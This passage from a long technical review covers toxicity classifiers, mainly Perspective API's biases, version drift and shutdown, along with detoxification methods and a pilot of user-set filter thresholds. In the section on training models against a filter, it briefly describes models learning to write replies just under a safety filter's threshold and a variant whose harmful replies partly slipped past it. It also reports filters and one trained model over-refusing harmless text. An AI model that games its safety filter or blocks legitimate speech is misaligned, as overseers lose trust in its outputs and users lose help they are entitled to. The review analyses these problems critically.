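A more basic problem is that Perspective scores each text without its context, so an insult between friends gets the same score as the same words from a stranger. Its interface has a field for the surrounding conversation, but according to the documentation that ModsysML copied, filling it in doesn't affect the score. The review also reports that the service reads only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from the published documentation. This matters little for short comments, but a chatbot's answer is often several paragraphs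 long, and Perspective would score only its opening lines.

### A yardstick that changed length

Jigsaw retrained its models from time to time and warned users that it could not announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the consequences by rescoring old texts with the service. Of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, which are the first halves of its sentences, 21,744 counted as toxic when they were scored before September 2020, but only 11,676 did in February 2023. The paper reports a 49% drop, although the two counts give 46%.

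Many of the changes were corrections. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Scores for some sentences with unusual spellings of swear words rose sharply. The new version was probably better for websites that used Perspective as a filter, but it caused trouble for researchers because language models tested in 2020 and 2023 were scored by different standards.

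HELM, a public benchmark for comparing language models, had this problem within about six months. It scored each model's output when the model was added and kept the result. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs from all 37 models in April 2023, the share of toxic text changed for only 13 models, but 24 moved in the ranking, because a model's rank can change when another model's score does. OpenAI's text-curie-001 climbed from 35th place to 23rd when its toxic share dropped from 10.7% to 9.0%. Such a large move from a small change suggests that many of the models' scores were too close for their exact rank to mean much. The models with the least toxic output kept roughly the same positions.

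### Who bears the errors

In 2018, Jigsaw's own researchers reported that Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that the raters' labels were accurate, but most of the training comments that contained words for a race, religion or gender were abusive, so the model learned to treat the words themselves as a sign of abuse. According to slides from a Data Council talk, the remedy was to add 4,620 harmless examples from Wikipedia articles to a training set of 127,820. Jigsaw chose and tested this remedy with a list of 51 identity terms, and Rieder and Skop point out that someone has to decide which terms go on such a list.

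Other services have the same weakness, sometimes to an extreme degree. The 2024 audit by Hartmann and colleagues tested Google's Natural Language service, which is separate from Perspective, on 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful. The service flagged 385 of the texts, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

Scores also vary between languages. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* reports that a polite sentence ending "This is my story, as a gay man" scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French. The 2026 review cites a 2021 test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2025) found that Perspective wrongly scores German text as more toxic than text in other languages. A deployer that uses one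 threshold for every language will be strict with its German users and may miss plain abuse in Hindi.

Perspective also does badly on counterspeech, in which people argue against hate and often quote it. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* describes a test by researchers at Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute and two other universities. Perspective correctly classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of the denunciations that quoted hate speech or referred to it directly. The researchers wrote these cases to expose weaknesses, so the figures don't show how often the error occurs on a real website. But a chatbot produces this kind of text when it explains why a slur is offensive.

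The 2026 review reports that Perspective disproportionately flags African American English, and that studies from 2019 and 2021 found the same in classifiers built by academics. The cause is unknown. It could be the choice of raters, their instructions or the texts they saw, but Jigsaw has not published enough about any of these for outsiders to find out.

Newer tests give little reason to think that the problem is solved. *SLAyiNG* (September 2025), a collection of queer slang, was used to test two classifiers on harmless examples. The classifier from the Dolma training corpus's filtering software wrongly flagged 7.8% of them, and one based on the HateBERT model flagged 31.2%. Reclaimed slurs scored highest, but some other slang scored just as high. Both classifiers are older than the test, however.

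The study of reclaimed slurs that Chance and Chang published in November 2026 covered more recent systems, including OpenAI's Omni-Moderation and three open-weight guard models (language models adapted for moderation), Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. On the study's 300 posts, the systems' agreement with the majority of community annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero. WildGuard flagged all the reclaimed uses as harmful, which may be partly because its developers designed it to judge conversations with chatbots. Low agreement among the annotators also limits how well any system could do. Still, always answering "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time, and only two systems beat that, both only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. The guard models are small and build on language models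 from 2024 or earlier, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

### Disagreement behind a single number

Even trained raters disagree about what is toxic. The five annotators in the study of election tweets had at least eight weeks of practice and training, and they all read the same 1,000 tweets. One labeled 12 as toxic and another labeled 103. Agreement among all five was 0.37, where 1 would be perfect.

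Some of this disagreement is related to raters' beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) asked politically and demographically diverse participants to rate posts and also measured their views. Conservative participants, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A deployer can't correct for such raters by adjusting the threshold, because lowering it to catch more of the anti-Black abuse they let pass will also block more of the harmless African American English they objected to.

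*Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* (2021), a survey of 17,280 people, found that ratings also vary with whether a person has experienced harassment, whether they belong to a frequently targeted group, and how they feel about filtering. Even people who agreed that a comment was toxic often disagreed about whether it was, say, a threat or an insult. Scoring the six attributes separately therefore doesn't remove this disagreement.

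A single toxicity score doesn't show which raters disagreed. Suppose ten people rate a joke containing a reclaimed slur. The three who belong to the group the slur targets find it harmless and the other seven find it toxic, so its label is 0.7. The same ten then rate a coded insult against that group. Only the three group members recognise it as toxic, so its label is 0.3. Even if a classifier predicts both labels perfectly, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 will block the joke and let the insult through, contrary to the unanimous opinion of the group members in both cases. The labels would be the same if the raters' disagreement had nothing to do with group membership.

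Hartmann and colleagues recommend that a successor to Perspective return a score for how much people agree and record how opinions differ between groups. A deployer could then at least recognise a disputed text, but would still have to decide whose judgment counts.

### Ten thousand replies

Even a classifier with low error rates can be wrong about most of the replies it flags. Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 replies and 1% of them are toxic. The classifier catches 90% of the toxic replies and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 90 toxic replies and 198 harmless ones, so about 69% of its flags are wrong.

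- There are 100 toxic replies, and the filter flags 90 of them.
- There are 9,900 harmless replies, and it flags 198 of them.

Only 90 of the 288 flagged replies (31%) are toxic. The rest are harmless replies that get blocked, and they outnumber the toxic ones because harmless replies are so much more common overall. On test sets with equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts, such as those in the 2024 audit, about 98% of the same filter's flags would be correct.

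Now suppose that 1,000 of the replies go to members of a minority, whose dialect or subject matter makes false positives three times as likely, but that the share of toxic replies is the same for everyone.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Toxic replies flagged | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 6% |
| Harmless replies flagged | 178 of 8,910 | 59 of 990 |
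| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 13% |

The minority receives a tenth of the replies but a quarter of the wrongful blocks. When the filter blocks a reply to someone in the minority, it is wrong 87% of the time. The overall false-positive rate rises only from 2% to 2.4%, so a deployer that looks only at the average could easily miss the difference.

In a 2024 audit, Perspective missed 20.9% of the hateful texts in Civil Comments, a set of fairly long reader comments, and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if 1% of 10,000 replies were toxic, Perspective would flag 79 replies correctly and 327 wrongly. The audit included only texts on which all the human annotators agreed, so these rates leave out disputed cases and are not unduly pessimistic.

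### After Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to changes in AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw isn't offering help with migration. From January 2027, nobody will be able to check an old score or rate a new model's output by the same standard. A lab that wants to show that its 2027 model writes less toxic text than a model from a 2023 paper will have to score both models' texts with another classifier, which is possible only if someone kept the old texts.

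To limit the damage, Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective to score 5.9 million snippets from 77 public datasets between May and August 2026, and released the results. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts. The archive has no scores for other texts, and it doesn't identify which version of the model produced each score. Perspective's developers never disclosed the version, so the team recorded the time of each request instead.

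The main alternatives differ in who defines toxicity and in whether a user can hold on to a fixed version.

| | Detoxify | OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Llama Guard and ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Public code and models | Free online service | Downloadable weights |
| Source of the definition | Data from Jigsaw's public competitions | OpenAI's 13 fixed categories | A written policy in the prompt |
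| Fixed version | Yes, if the user keeps a copy | No, the model behind the name may change | Yes, if the user keeps both the weights and the policy |

Detoxify is the most similar to Perspective, though it covers 7 languages to Perspective's 18, and it shares some of Perspective's faults. Detoxify's makers warn in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* that swearing or insults almost always lead to a high score, whatever the author's intent. For example, "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.7%. Using OpenAI's endpoint again means depending on a single company, which is what made Perspective's closure so disruptive. Guard models let the deployer change the definition, but their scores are no easier to interpret. ShieldGemma's score is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a text violates the policy, which again does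 not measure severity. According to the review, no available classifier both allows results to be reproduced and comes with a clear statement of what it measures.

A deployer can't assume that two classifiers with similar definitions of toxicity will behave alike. Google still offers the Natural Language service tested in the 2024 audit. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* lists a "Toxic" category for content that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, which is Jigsaw's definition without the part about leaving a discussion. In the audit, this service wrongly flagged 58.4% of the harmless texts in Civil Comments, while Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3%.

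Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw has been open about it, publishing descriptions of its models, training data and bias tests. Hartmann and colleagues caution that the amount of criticism doesn't make Perspective worse than tools nobody can inspect. The 2024 audit supports them. Of the five services, Perspective had the lowest false-positive rate on two of the four datasets, although it also missed the most hate speech on the two that contained mainly implicit hate. A company that switches to a less studied classifier will find less published criticism of it, so it will need to run its own tests to learn whether the new classifier is more accurate.

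## How are toxicity scores used to change what a model writes?

A filter uses a toxicity score once, when the text is finished, and can only show the text or withhold it. Developers can also use these scores earlier, to choose training text, change the odds of each token as the model writes, or push the model's activations away from patterns associated with abuse. If this works, the user gets an answer instead of a stock refusal, but can't tell that the system intervened, which a refusal would have made clear. For example, a history of the word "queer" that a classifier has steered towards blander words looks like any other answer.

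### A test made of half-sentences

Much of this research relies on *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a test built from sentences on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The team scored the sentences with Perspective API and, because toxic sentences are rare, drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They then cut each sentence in half and had language models continue the first half for up to 20 tokens.

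Since models pick tokens partly at random, the team sampled 25 continuations per prompt and reported two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged across prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more.

Even when the prompt was not toxic, the toxicity probability, which is the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25, was 48% for GPT-2 and 50% for GPT-3. If each continuation is toxic with probability *q*, this chance is 1 − (1 − *q*)²⁵, which reaches 48% when *q* is only 2.6%. (The true average is probably somewhat higher, because *q* varies between prompts.) Even 2.6% is a lot for a product such as autocomplete. Some of the harmless prompts that led to toxic continuations contained an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of", which many web writers had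 followed with something rude.

The same paper tested several remedies on GPT-2. Banning a list of swear words and slurs lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts only from 48% to 43%. Further training on about 150,000 non-toxic documents lowered it to 23%. The lowest figure, 17%, came from Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), which uses a classifier to adjust the model's activations at every token. But the PPLM figure is based on only 10 continuations per prompt, because each took 14 seconds to generate instead of 0.2. With fewer continuations, a toxic one is less likely to appear.

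These comparisons help explain why the test became standard. The prompts were public, a program graded the output, and anyone with a new method for controlling text could compare its results with published scores.

### Changing the odds of the next token

The simplest step beyond blocking a text is to have the model try again. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had a model write up to four continuations, stopping at the first one that a classifier scored below 0.01. If none scored that low, they kept the lowest-scoring one. This cut the toxicity probability from 44% to 5% on non-toxic prompts, but it was still 31% on toxic prompts, because a model that rarely writes an acceptable continuation may not produce one within four attempts.

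Guided decoding intervenes before the text is complete. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, derive it from Bayes' rule. If *a* stands for the desired attribute, such as "the finished text is not toxic", then

p(next token | text so far, *a*) ∝ p(next token | text so far) × p(*a* | text so far, next token)

The sign ∝ means that the products must be divided by their sum so that they add up to 1. The language model supplies the first factor, and a classifier computes the second from the text so far plus each candidate token. The program multiplies the two factors, rescales the results, draws a token and repeats the process for the next one.

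Suppose a model is writing the history of "queer" and has written "activists began to reclaim". For the next word, it gives "queer" a probability of 0.6 and "the" a probability of 0.4. A classifier gives the text a toxicity score of 0.8 with "queer" and 0.05 with "the". One way to penalise toxicity is to multiply each word's probability by exp(−2 × toxicity score).

| Next token | Probability | Toxicity | Multiplier | Product | New probability |
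|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "queer" | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.202 | 0.121 | 0.25 |
| "the" | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.905 | 0.362 | 0.75 |

The FUDGE formula would multiply the probabilities by the chance that the text is not toxic, 0.2 and 0.95, and give nearly the same result, 0.24 and 0.76. In the penalty version, the number 2 sets the strength, and each user can have a different value. At 0 the probabilities don't change, and at 5 "queer" falls to about 3%. No finite penalty removes a token completely. In this example, the filter wrongly scores "queer" as toxic, so the penalty makes the model less likely to write it.

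Yang and Klein's contribution was to have the classifier predict whether the finished text would have the desired attribute, instead of judging only the fragment. They trained it on the beginnings of texts, each labelled by whether the whole text had the attribute. When the guided model had to finish a couplet with a rhyme for "fear" on the tenth syllable, it wrote "That's pretty clear", using "pretty" to put "clear" in the right place. It met all the rules for metre, rhyme and sentence ending in 44% of couplets, compared with 21% for a model fine-tuned on the task and none for unguided GPT-2. Yang and Klein tested the method on poetry, topic and formality, but not toxicity. They note that it can't guarantee the attribute, because the classifier only estimates it and the program considers only the 200 most likely tokens.

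Running a classifier on every candidate is slow when the vocabulary has 20,000 tokens or more. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, replaced the classifier with a small language model trained to write in two modes, toxic and non-toxic. If both modes are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

p(non-toxic | text) = p(text | non-toxic) / [p(text | non-toxic) + p(text | toxic)]

A text that is four times as probable in toxic mode as in non-toxic mode has a 0.2 chance of being non-toxic. Running the small model once in each mode is enough to score every possible next token. Guided generation took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the unguided model and 3.1 for PPLM.

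Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two separate models, an expert trained on non-toxic comments and an anti-expert trained on toxic ones. The new probability of a token is

p(token) × [p_expert(token) / p_anti-expert(token)]^α, rescaled to add up to 1

With α = 2, the setting in their experiments, a token keeps a quarter of its original weight before rescaling if the anti-expert gives it twice the probability that the expert does. The team compared methods on 10,000 non-toxic prompts and measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability.

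| Method, applied to GPT-2 Large | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, both models | 12.8% | 32.4 |

PPLM barely helped in this comparison, with a toxicity probability of 51.8% on a smaller set of prompts. GeDi's high perplexity seems inconsistent with Krause and colleagues' claim that the method did not sacrifice linguistic quality.

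Because Perspective's scores are unreliable, Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of continuations. The raters chose DExperts as less toxic 10% more often than plain GPT-2, and judged the two equally fluent. Most random continuations contain nothing toxic, so most pairs differed little in toxicity, which helps explain why this gap is modest next to the fourfold drop in the automatic measure. The team also found that about 650 toxic comments were enough for DExperts to match GeDi's average maximum toxicity. A group with its own idea of what is offensive could plausibly collect that many examples.

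### Pushing the activations

Guided decoding leaves the model's internal workings alone and changes only its last step. Activation steering acts earlier. Researchers usually run the model on toxic and non-toxic examples, average the activations for each group at some layer, and subtract the toxic average from the non-toxic one. The result, *v*, is a direction in the space of activations. While the model writes, a program adds a multiple of it to the current activations *h*:

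*h* → *h* + *αv*

The push is the same whether the model is about to write an insult or a recipe, and pushing when there is no toxicity to prevent makes the model perform worse. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) tested a method of this kind on Llama-3-8B in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. The method cut toxic continuations from 5.1% to 0.6%, but the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 66% to 48%.

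Their own method, A-LQR, is a feedback controller of the sort Amo Alonso and Pavone call for. At each layer, it measures how far the activations already lie along *v*, compares this with a target, and sets the correction *u* accordingly:

*u* = (target − *v*·*h*) *Kv*

Here *v* has length 1. If the target is 5, a reading of 3 produces twice the correction that a reading of 4 does, and a reading of 5 produces none. The matrix *K* comes from the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method in control theory that minimises a weighted sum of the remaining error and the size of the corrections. Computing *K* requires predicting how a change at one layer will affect the layers after it. Those layers are not linear, but Skifstad and colleagues found that a given layer responds to small changes in broadly similar ways across different texts. They could therefore make one linear approximation of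 each layer and compute *K* in advance, so only a few multiplications remain to be done while the model writes.

A-LQR was tested on eight open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In each of five runs, each model continued 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and a classifier based on the RoBERTa language model labelled the continuations. The table shows results for five of the models before and after steering.

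| Model | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40% → 0.04% | 8.9 → 11.9 | 33.6% → 34.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40% → 0.12% | 9.0 → 22.4 | 66.5% → 65.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% → 0.12% | 6.7 → 8.4 | 66.0% → 67.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% → 0.12% | 8.3 → 9.0 | 79.4% → 78.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% → 0.22% | 8.6 → 8.8 | 82.5% → 82.8% |

The reduction in toxic continuations ranges from 110-fold on the smallest model to fivefold on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where the rate fell from 5.64% to 1.12%. The extreme ratios are imprecise because they depend on very few texts. For example, 0.04% of 5,000 continuations is two texts. Knowledge scores hardly changed, a clear improvement on the fixed push. Perplexity rose on every model, though only slightly on the largest, and the jump on Qwen-2.5-3B remains unexplained.

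The paper also proves a bound on how far *v*·*h* can deviate from its target. This provides only a limited safety guarantee, because the bound depends on constants that the team estimated from sample texts, and it constrains an internal measurement that is only loosely connected to whether a reader would find the words toxic.

Existing methods such as DSAS adjust how strongly they steer at each token. To avoid unnecessary pushes, *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, September 2026) also selects which neurons to steer, where a neuron is a single number in the list of activations. It permanently excludes neurons whose values hardly differ between toxic and non-toxic examples. For each remaining neuron, it fits one bell curve to the values from toxic examples and another to those from non-toxic examples, then pushes the neuron only when its current value is more likely under the toxic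 curve. Suppose a neuron averages 1.0 on toxic text and 0.2 on non-toxic text, with the same spread. GAPS pushes it at 0.9 but not at 0.3.

On Gemma-3 4B, 500 toxic prompts with ten continuations each gave these results:

- Without steering, 6.52% of continuations were toxic, or 326 out of 5,000.
- With DSAS alone, 3.52% were toxic, or 176.
- With DSAS and GAPS, 0.48% were toxic, or 24.

For both steered results, perplexity on Wikipedia text could rise by at most 5%, and the probability the model gave to correct MMLU answers could fall by at most 3%. The gain was smaller on Qwen-3 1.7B, where the figure fell from 4.06% with DSAS to 2.32% with both methods. The team tuned one GAPS threshold on the same Gemma test that produced the headline figure, but the other values they tried gave between 0.40% and 0.70%, so the choice made little difference. They also picked each method's steering strength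 by its results on the test prompts, which makes all the methods compared look better than they would on new prompts.

### When one classifier both steers and grades

Fereidouni and colleagues sorted their examples into toxic and non-toxic using Perspective's scores, so their direction *v* partly reflects Perspective's mistakes, but they graded the results with a different classifier. When the same classifier labels the examples, guides the writing and grades the outcome, the experiment can't reveal that classifier's errors.

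Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies, 100 of which are toxic. A toxicity classifier flags 50 of the toxic replies, misses the other 50, and wrongly flags 50 harmless ones. A developer then steers the model until the classifier flags nothing, and the model replaces every flagged reply with a harmless one.

| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic according to the classifier | 100 | 0 |
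| Actually toxic | 100 | 50 |
| Harmless replies that the model no longer writes | 0 | 50 |

Half of the toxic replies remain, and the model has stopped writing 50 replies that were fine, even though the problem is solved by the classifier's measure.

The 2020 experiments were partly circular because Perspective selected the non-toxic documents for further training and also scored the resulting model's output. Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective with their own judgment and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents but only 80% on 100 texts generated by GPT-2, so it was less accurate on the kind of text it was used to score.

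A separate grader helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the filter's. Welbl and colleagues filtered outputs with their own classifier so that they could grade with Perspective. But they trained that classifier on Civil Comments, a dataset associated with Perspective's developer, Jigsaw, so the two may well have made some of the same mistakes.

Human ratings are a stronger check. Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per method, and the raters confirmed that the methods reduced toxicity. However, after the team applied strong measures, the raters judged most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 on Perspective to be harmless. As in the earlier example of 10,000 replies, false positives make up most of the high scores once real toxicity is rare. After the strictest filtering of the training data, 30.2% of the continuations that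 scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". In a summary of the work, Welbl and colleagues suggested that automatic measures of toxicity might have reached "an exhaustion point".

Human and automatic toxicity scores also differed on dialect. When the filtered model continued tweets in African American English, Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the prompts, compared with 14% for tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English. Human raters found similar, low levels of toxicity for both. They rated only 100 samples for each model and dialect, so they could have missed a small difference, and agreement among them was only moderate, at 0.49. Human rating is too slow and expensive to use on every version of a model, but it can show when a classifier's scores are no longer a good measure of toxicity.

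### What else disappears with the toxicity

In the worked example, steering made the model lose 50 harmless replies. Two studies from 2021 examined what real models lose this way.

Welbl and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on web text, then trained it again after removing documents with Perspective toxicity scores above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. The resulting model predicted ordinary text about as badly as an unfiltered model less than a third its size. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about female and male actors equally well, but afterwards it did worse on those about women. Of the four ethnic groups tested, its predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. They also worsened more for tweets in African American English than for those in White-Aligned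 English.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with methods that act while the model writes. PPLM multiplied GPT-2's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The team also compared equivalent tweets in two dialects. Without any intervention, perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for White-Aligned English. The ratio climbed to almost 400 as they increased the strength of GeDi. Crowd workers also found that the detoxified models were more likely to change the subject when the prompt was in African American English.

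Xu and colleagues attribute this to a known bias in toxicity datasets, where African American English and words for minorities are often labeled toxic. A method that learns from such data steers the model away from both, as well as from abuse. Speakers may then have to switch to another dialect to get a good answer. A filter with the same bias would at least not damage the model's ability to understand such language.

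Such losses are easy to miss because they may barely change the standard measure, prediction error. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least *ε*, it can't raise the prediction error on a text of *n* tokens by more than −ln(*ε*)/*n* per token. If a filter let through only one in a hundred texts about female actors, readers would almost never see the model write about these women. But on texts of 100 tokens, the error would rise by at most 4.6/100 = 0.046, compared with an ordinary error of about 3.4.

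These were small models that continued text, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current chatbots. The concern still applies to evaluations of newer methods. The budget in *GAPS* covers Wikipedia text and exam questions, and the A-LQR experiments measure perplexity, variety of output and performance on exam questions. Overall figures like these could look good even if a model got much worse at one dialect.

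### Training a model for the filter it will face

Most products use both a model and a toxicity filter, so a developer might train the model to write replies that pass the filter. If the filter's threshold is 0.5 and training rewards only passing, a reply that scores 0.49 earns the same reward as one that scores 0.01. The model may then learn to write replies that score just below the threshold, where the filter makes most of its mistakes.

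Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, propose the opposite, a method called Boundary Guidance, which they first released in October 2025. Their argument assumes that showing a text becomes less valuable as its score rises, while blocking it becomes more valuable. For instance, let showing a text with score *t* be worth 1 − *t* and blocking it be worth *t*. The best threshold is 0.5, where both are worth 0.5. At a score of 0.1, the system shows the text and gains 0.9, and at 0.9 it blocks the text and also gains 0.9. The system does worst exactly at the threshold. The method therefore uses reinforcement learning with the reward

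*R* = helpfulness score + |*t* − 0.5|

where a separate model supplies the helpfulness score. The second term is the same for a reply that scores 0.05 and one that scores 0.95. A clearly harmful reply earns as much from it as a clearly safe one, since the filter will catch it.

The team trained four models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using the guard model Llama Guard 2 as the filter. They then had GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training, judge the resulting responses. The average harmfulness rating fell from 0.19 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.14 to 0.03 for the 14-billion-parameter version. Helpfulness improved significantly on two models and didn't change significantly on the other two.

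Whether the method works depends on the filter. In a version without the helpfulness score, Qwen2.5-7B's average helpfulness rating dropped from 2.99 to 2.10 when the team replaced Llama Guard with a guard model of 2 billion parameters. The smallest Qwen model, trained in the same way with Llama Guard, refused almost everything. Ball and Haupt also acknowledge that the method could make matters worse where a filter is confident and wrong. The history of "queer", which scores 0.74, earns 0.24 from the second term, while a vague answer that scores 0.05 because it never uses the word earns 0.45.

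Another variant shows why it is risky to judge the model and the filter separately. The team rewarded more clearly harmful replies to harmful prompts, expecting them to be easier for the filter to block. The replies did become more explicit, but some still got past the filter. Harmfulness rose on three of the four models, including from 0.14 to 0.27 on the largest.

A model trained this way may be safe only with its filter. If a deployer switches to another classifier or lets users raise the threshold, users could see some replies that the old filter would have blocked. Ball and Haupt leave to future work the question of what happens when the classifier changes after training.

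## What happens when users set their own tolerance for toxic language?

In most products, a developer or deployer chooses the toxicity threshold rather than the user. Chien and colleagues built a chatbot that asks the user what to do with replies that score moderately high for toxicity, instead of blocking them all. They wanted to allow language reclamation, which a fixed filter can obstruct even when it works as intended.

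### Why a fixed filter gets in the way of reclamation

A word such as "queer" changes meaning because people keep using it in the new sense. A toxicity classifier learns from the judgments of past raters and applies them to every later conversation, an effect that Chien and colleagues call value-locking. If a chatbot answers "I don't know" whenever the word comes up, people who want to establish the new sense can't use the chatbot to discuss or explain it. Retraining helps, but the classifier always lags behind because new ratings only record a change that has already spread.

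Declaring a reclaimed word like "queer" harmless for everyone isn't a good solution, because members of the same community disagree about such words. A man who had "queer" shouted at him in the 1970s and a student who calls herself queer may want opposite settings. Chien and colleagues warn that assuming a whole group reads a word the same way can be a form of erasure. This is a reason to let individuals choose their own settings.

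Letting users set their own tolerance for toxic language is modeled on algorithmic recourse, a person's ability to get an automated decision changed. Researchers developed the idea for decisions such as lending and hiring. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that paying off a certain debt would reverse the decision. The change has to be feasible, so it can't require the applicant to become younger. In a chatbot, however, the filter often flags the subject the user wants to discuss, and dropping the subject doesn't solve the user's problem. The chatbot therefore lets users change the rule rather than their own input.

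### Two thresholds instead of one

The system has two thresholds, 0.35 and 0.7. It deletes very common words from a reply, splits the rest into overlapping phrases of two and three words, and scores each phrase with Perspective API. The highest score determines what happens to the whole reply.

| Highest phrase score | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | Shows the reply |
| From 0.35 to just under 0.7 | Describes the problem and lets the user choose |
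| 0.7 or higher | Sends a stock message, with no choice |

The deployer thus keeps a fixed limit at 0.7, which no user can move, and users get an adjustable range below it. Chien and colleagues suggest that a company might reserve the fixed limit for text that could expose it to legal liability, and be more flexible about text that is legal but offends against some cultural norm. (At one point their prose calls the flexible threshold the higher of the two, but the algorithm and the settings show that it is the lower.)

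In the adjustable range, the user first sees a short preview that quotes the two highest-scoring phrases and lists their probable categories, such as insult or identity attack. If the user declines, the reply stays hidden and the system suppresses the phrase from then on. If the user accepts, the system shows the reply and asks how to handle similar replies in the future. Depending on the answer, it either exempts the phrase from later scoring or asks again next time. The paper's text also describes an answer that blocks the phrase for the rest of the session, but the printed algorithm has no such branch.

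The preview has an awkward side effect. To find out whether they want to avoid an offensive phrase, users have to read it.

The fixed limit can also block harmless text. If a phrase in the text on the history of "queer" scored 0.74, as the whole text did in the earlier example, the user would get the stock message and no preview. Users can therefore correct only the mistakes that fall between the two thresholds.

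### The pilot study

The team recruited 30 volunteers through Google DeepMind's internal chat channels and analysed the results of the 27 who passed an attention check. Each participant had two conversations of up to ten minutes about identity with a chatbot built on DeepMind's Chinchilla model. One conversation used the recourse system, and the other used a fixed filter that blocked every reply with a score of 0.35 or more. The order was random, and the instructions didn't explain the difference.

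| | Fixed filter | Recourse system |
|---|---|---|
| Times the filter was triggered, mean | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Stock messages, median | 3 | 2 |
| User messages, mean | 24 | 21 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 58.9 | 66.8 |

Participants accepted every preview the system offered. The team reports that in their follow-up choices, participants changed future filtering 68.3% of the time, left it unchanged 14.5% of the time, and put off the decision 17.1% of the time. Usability rose by an estimated 7.9 points (95% confidence interval: 2.6 to 13.8). Participants also agreed more strongly that the chatbot was easy to use and met their requirements.

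It's unclear whether participants used the follow-up choices to request more filtering or less. When asked whether the system should "filter responses like this in the future", they answered "yes" 68.3% of the time. Taken literally, a "yes" requests more filtering. But the team counts these answers as a use of recourse and links them to the drop in filtering, which suggests that it understood them as requests for less.

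The drop in stock messages from 4.8 to 2.4 doesn't depend on those answers. The fixed filter blocked everything with a toxicity score of 0.35 or higher, while the recourse system blocked outright only from 0.7. Since participants opened every preview, they were almost certain to see fewer stock messages.

A fixed filter with a threshold of 0.7 might have worked just as well for these participants without asking them any questions, but the pilot didn't test one. The team set the pilot's fixed filter at 0.35, much stricter than the 0.7 to 0.9 that Jigsaw recommends for most purposes, to make sure that participants would encounter the mechanism. The fixed filter also scored whole replies while the recourse system scored phrases, so the choice offered to users was not the only difference between the two. The usability gain may come from the choice, from the looser filter, or from both.

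The sample is another limitation. The volunteers worked at a technology company and came from groups interested in responsible AI and the social effects of technology. They were probably more curious about blocked text than most people and less likely to be upset by it. The team asked no demographic questions, so nobody knows how many participants belonged to the communities that recourse is meant to help. Chien and colleagues acknowledge this and present the study as a pilot rather than a test of a hypothesis.

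The participants' comments show how a filter can redirect a conversation. One said the stock messages about race and LGBT rights "made me mostly discuss class issues". Another tried to work out which questions about identity would get past the filter.

### Why users felt less in control

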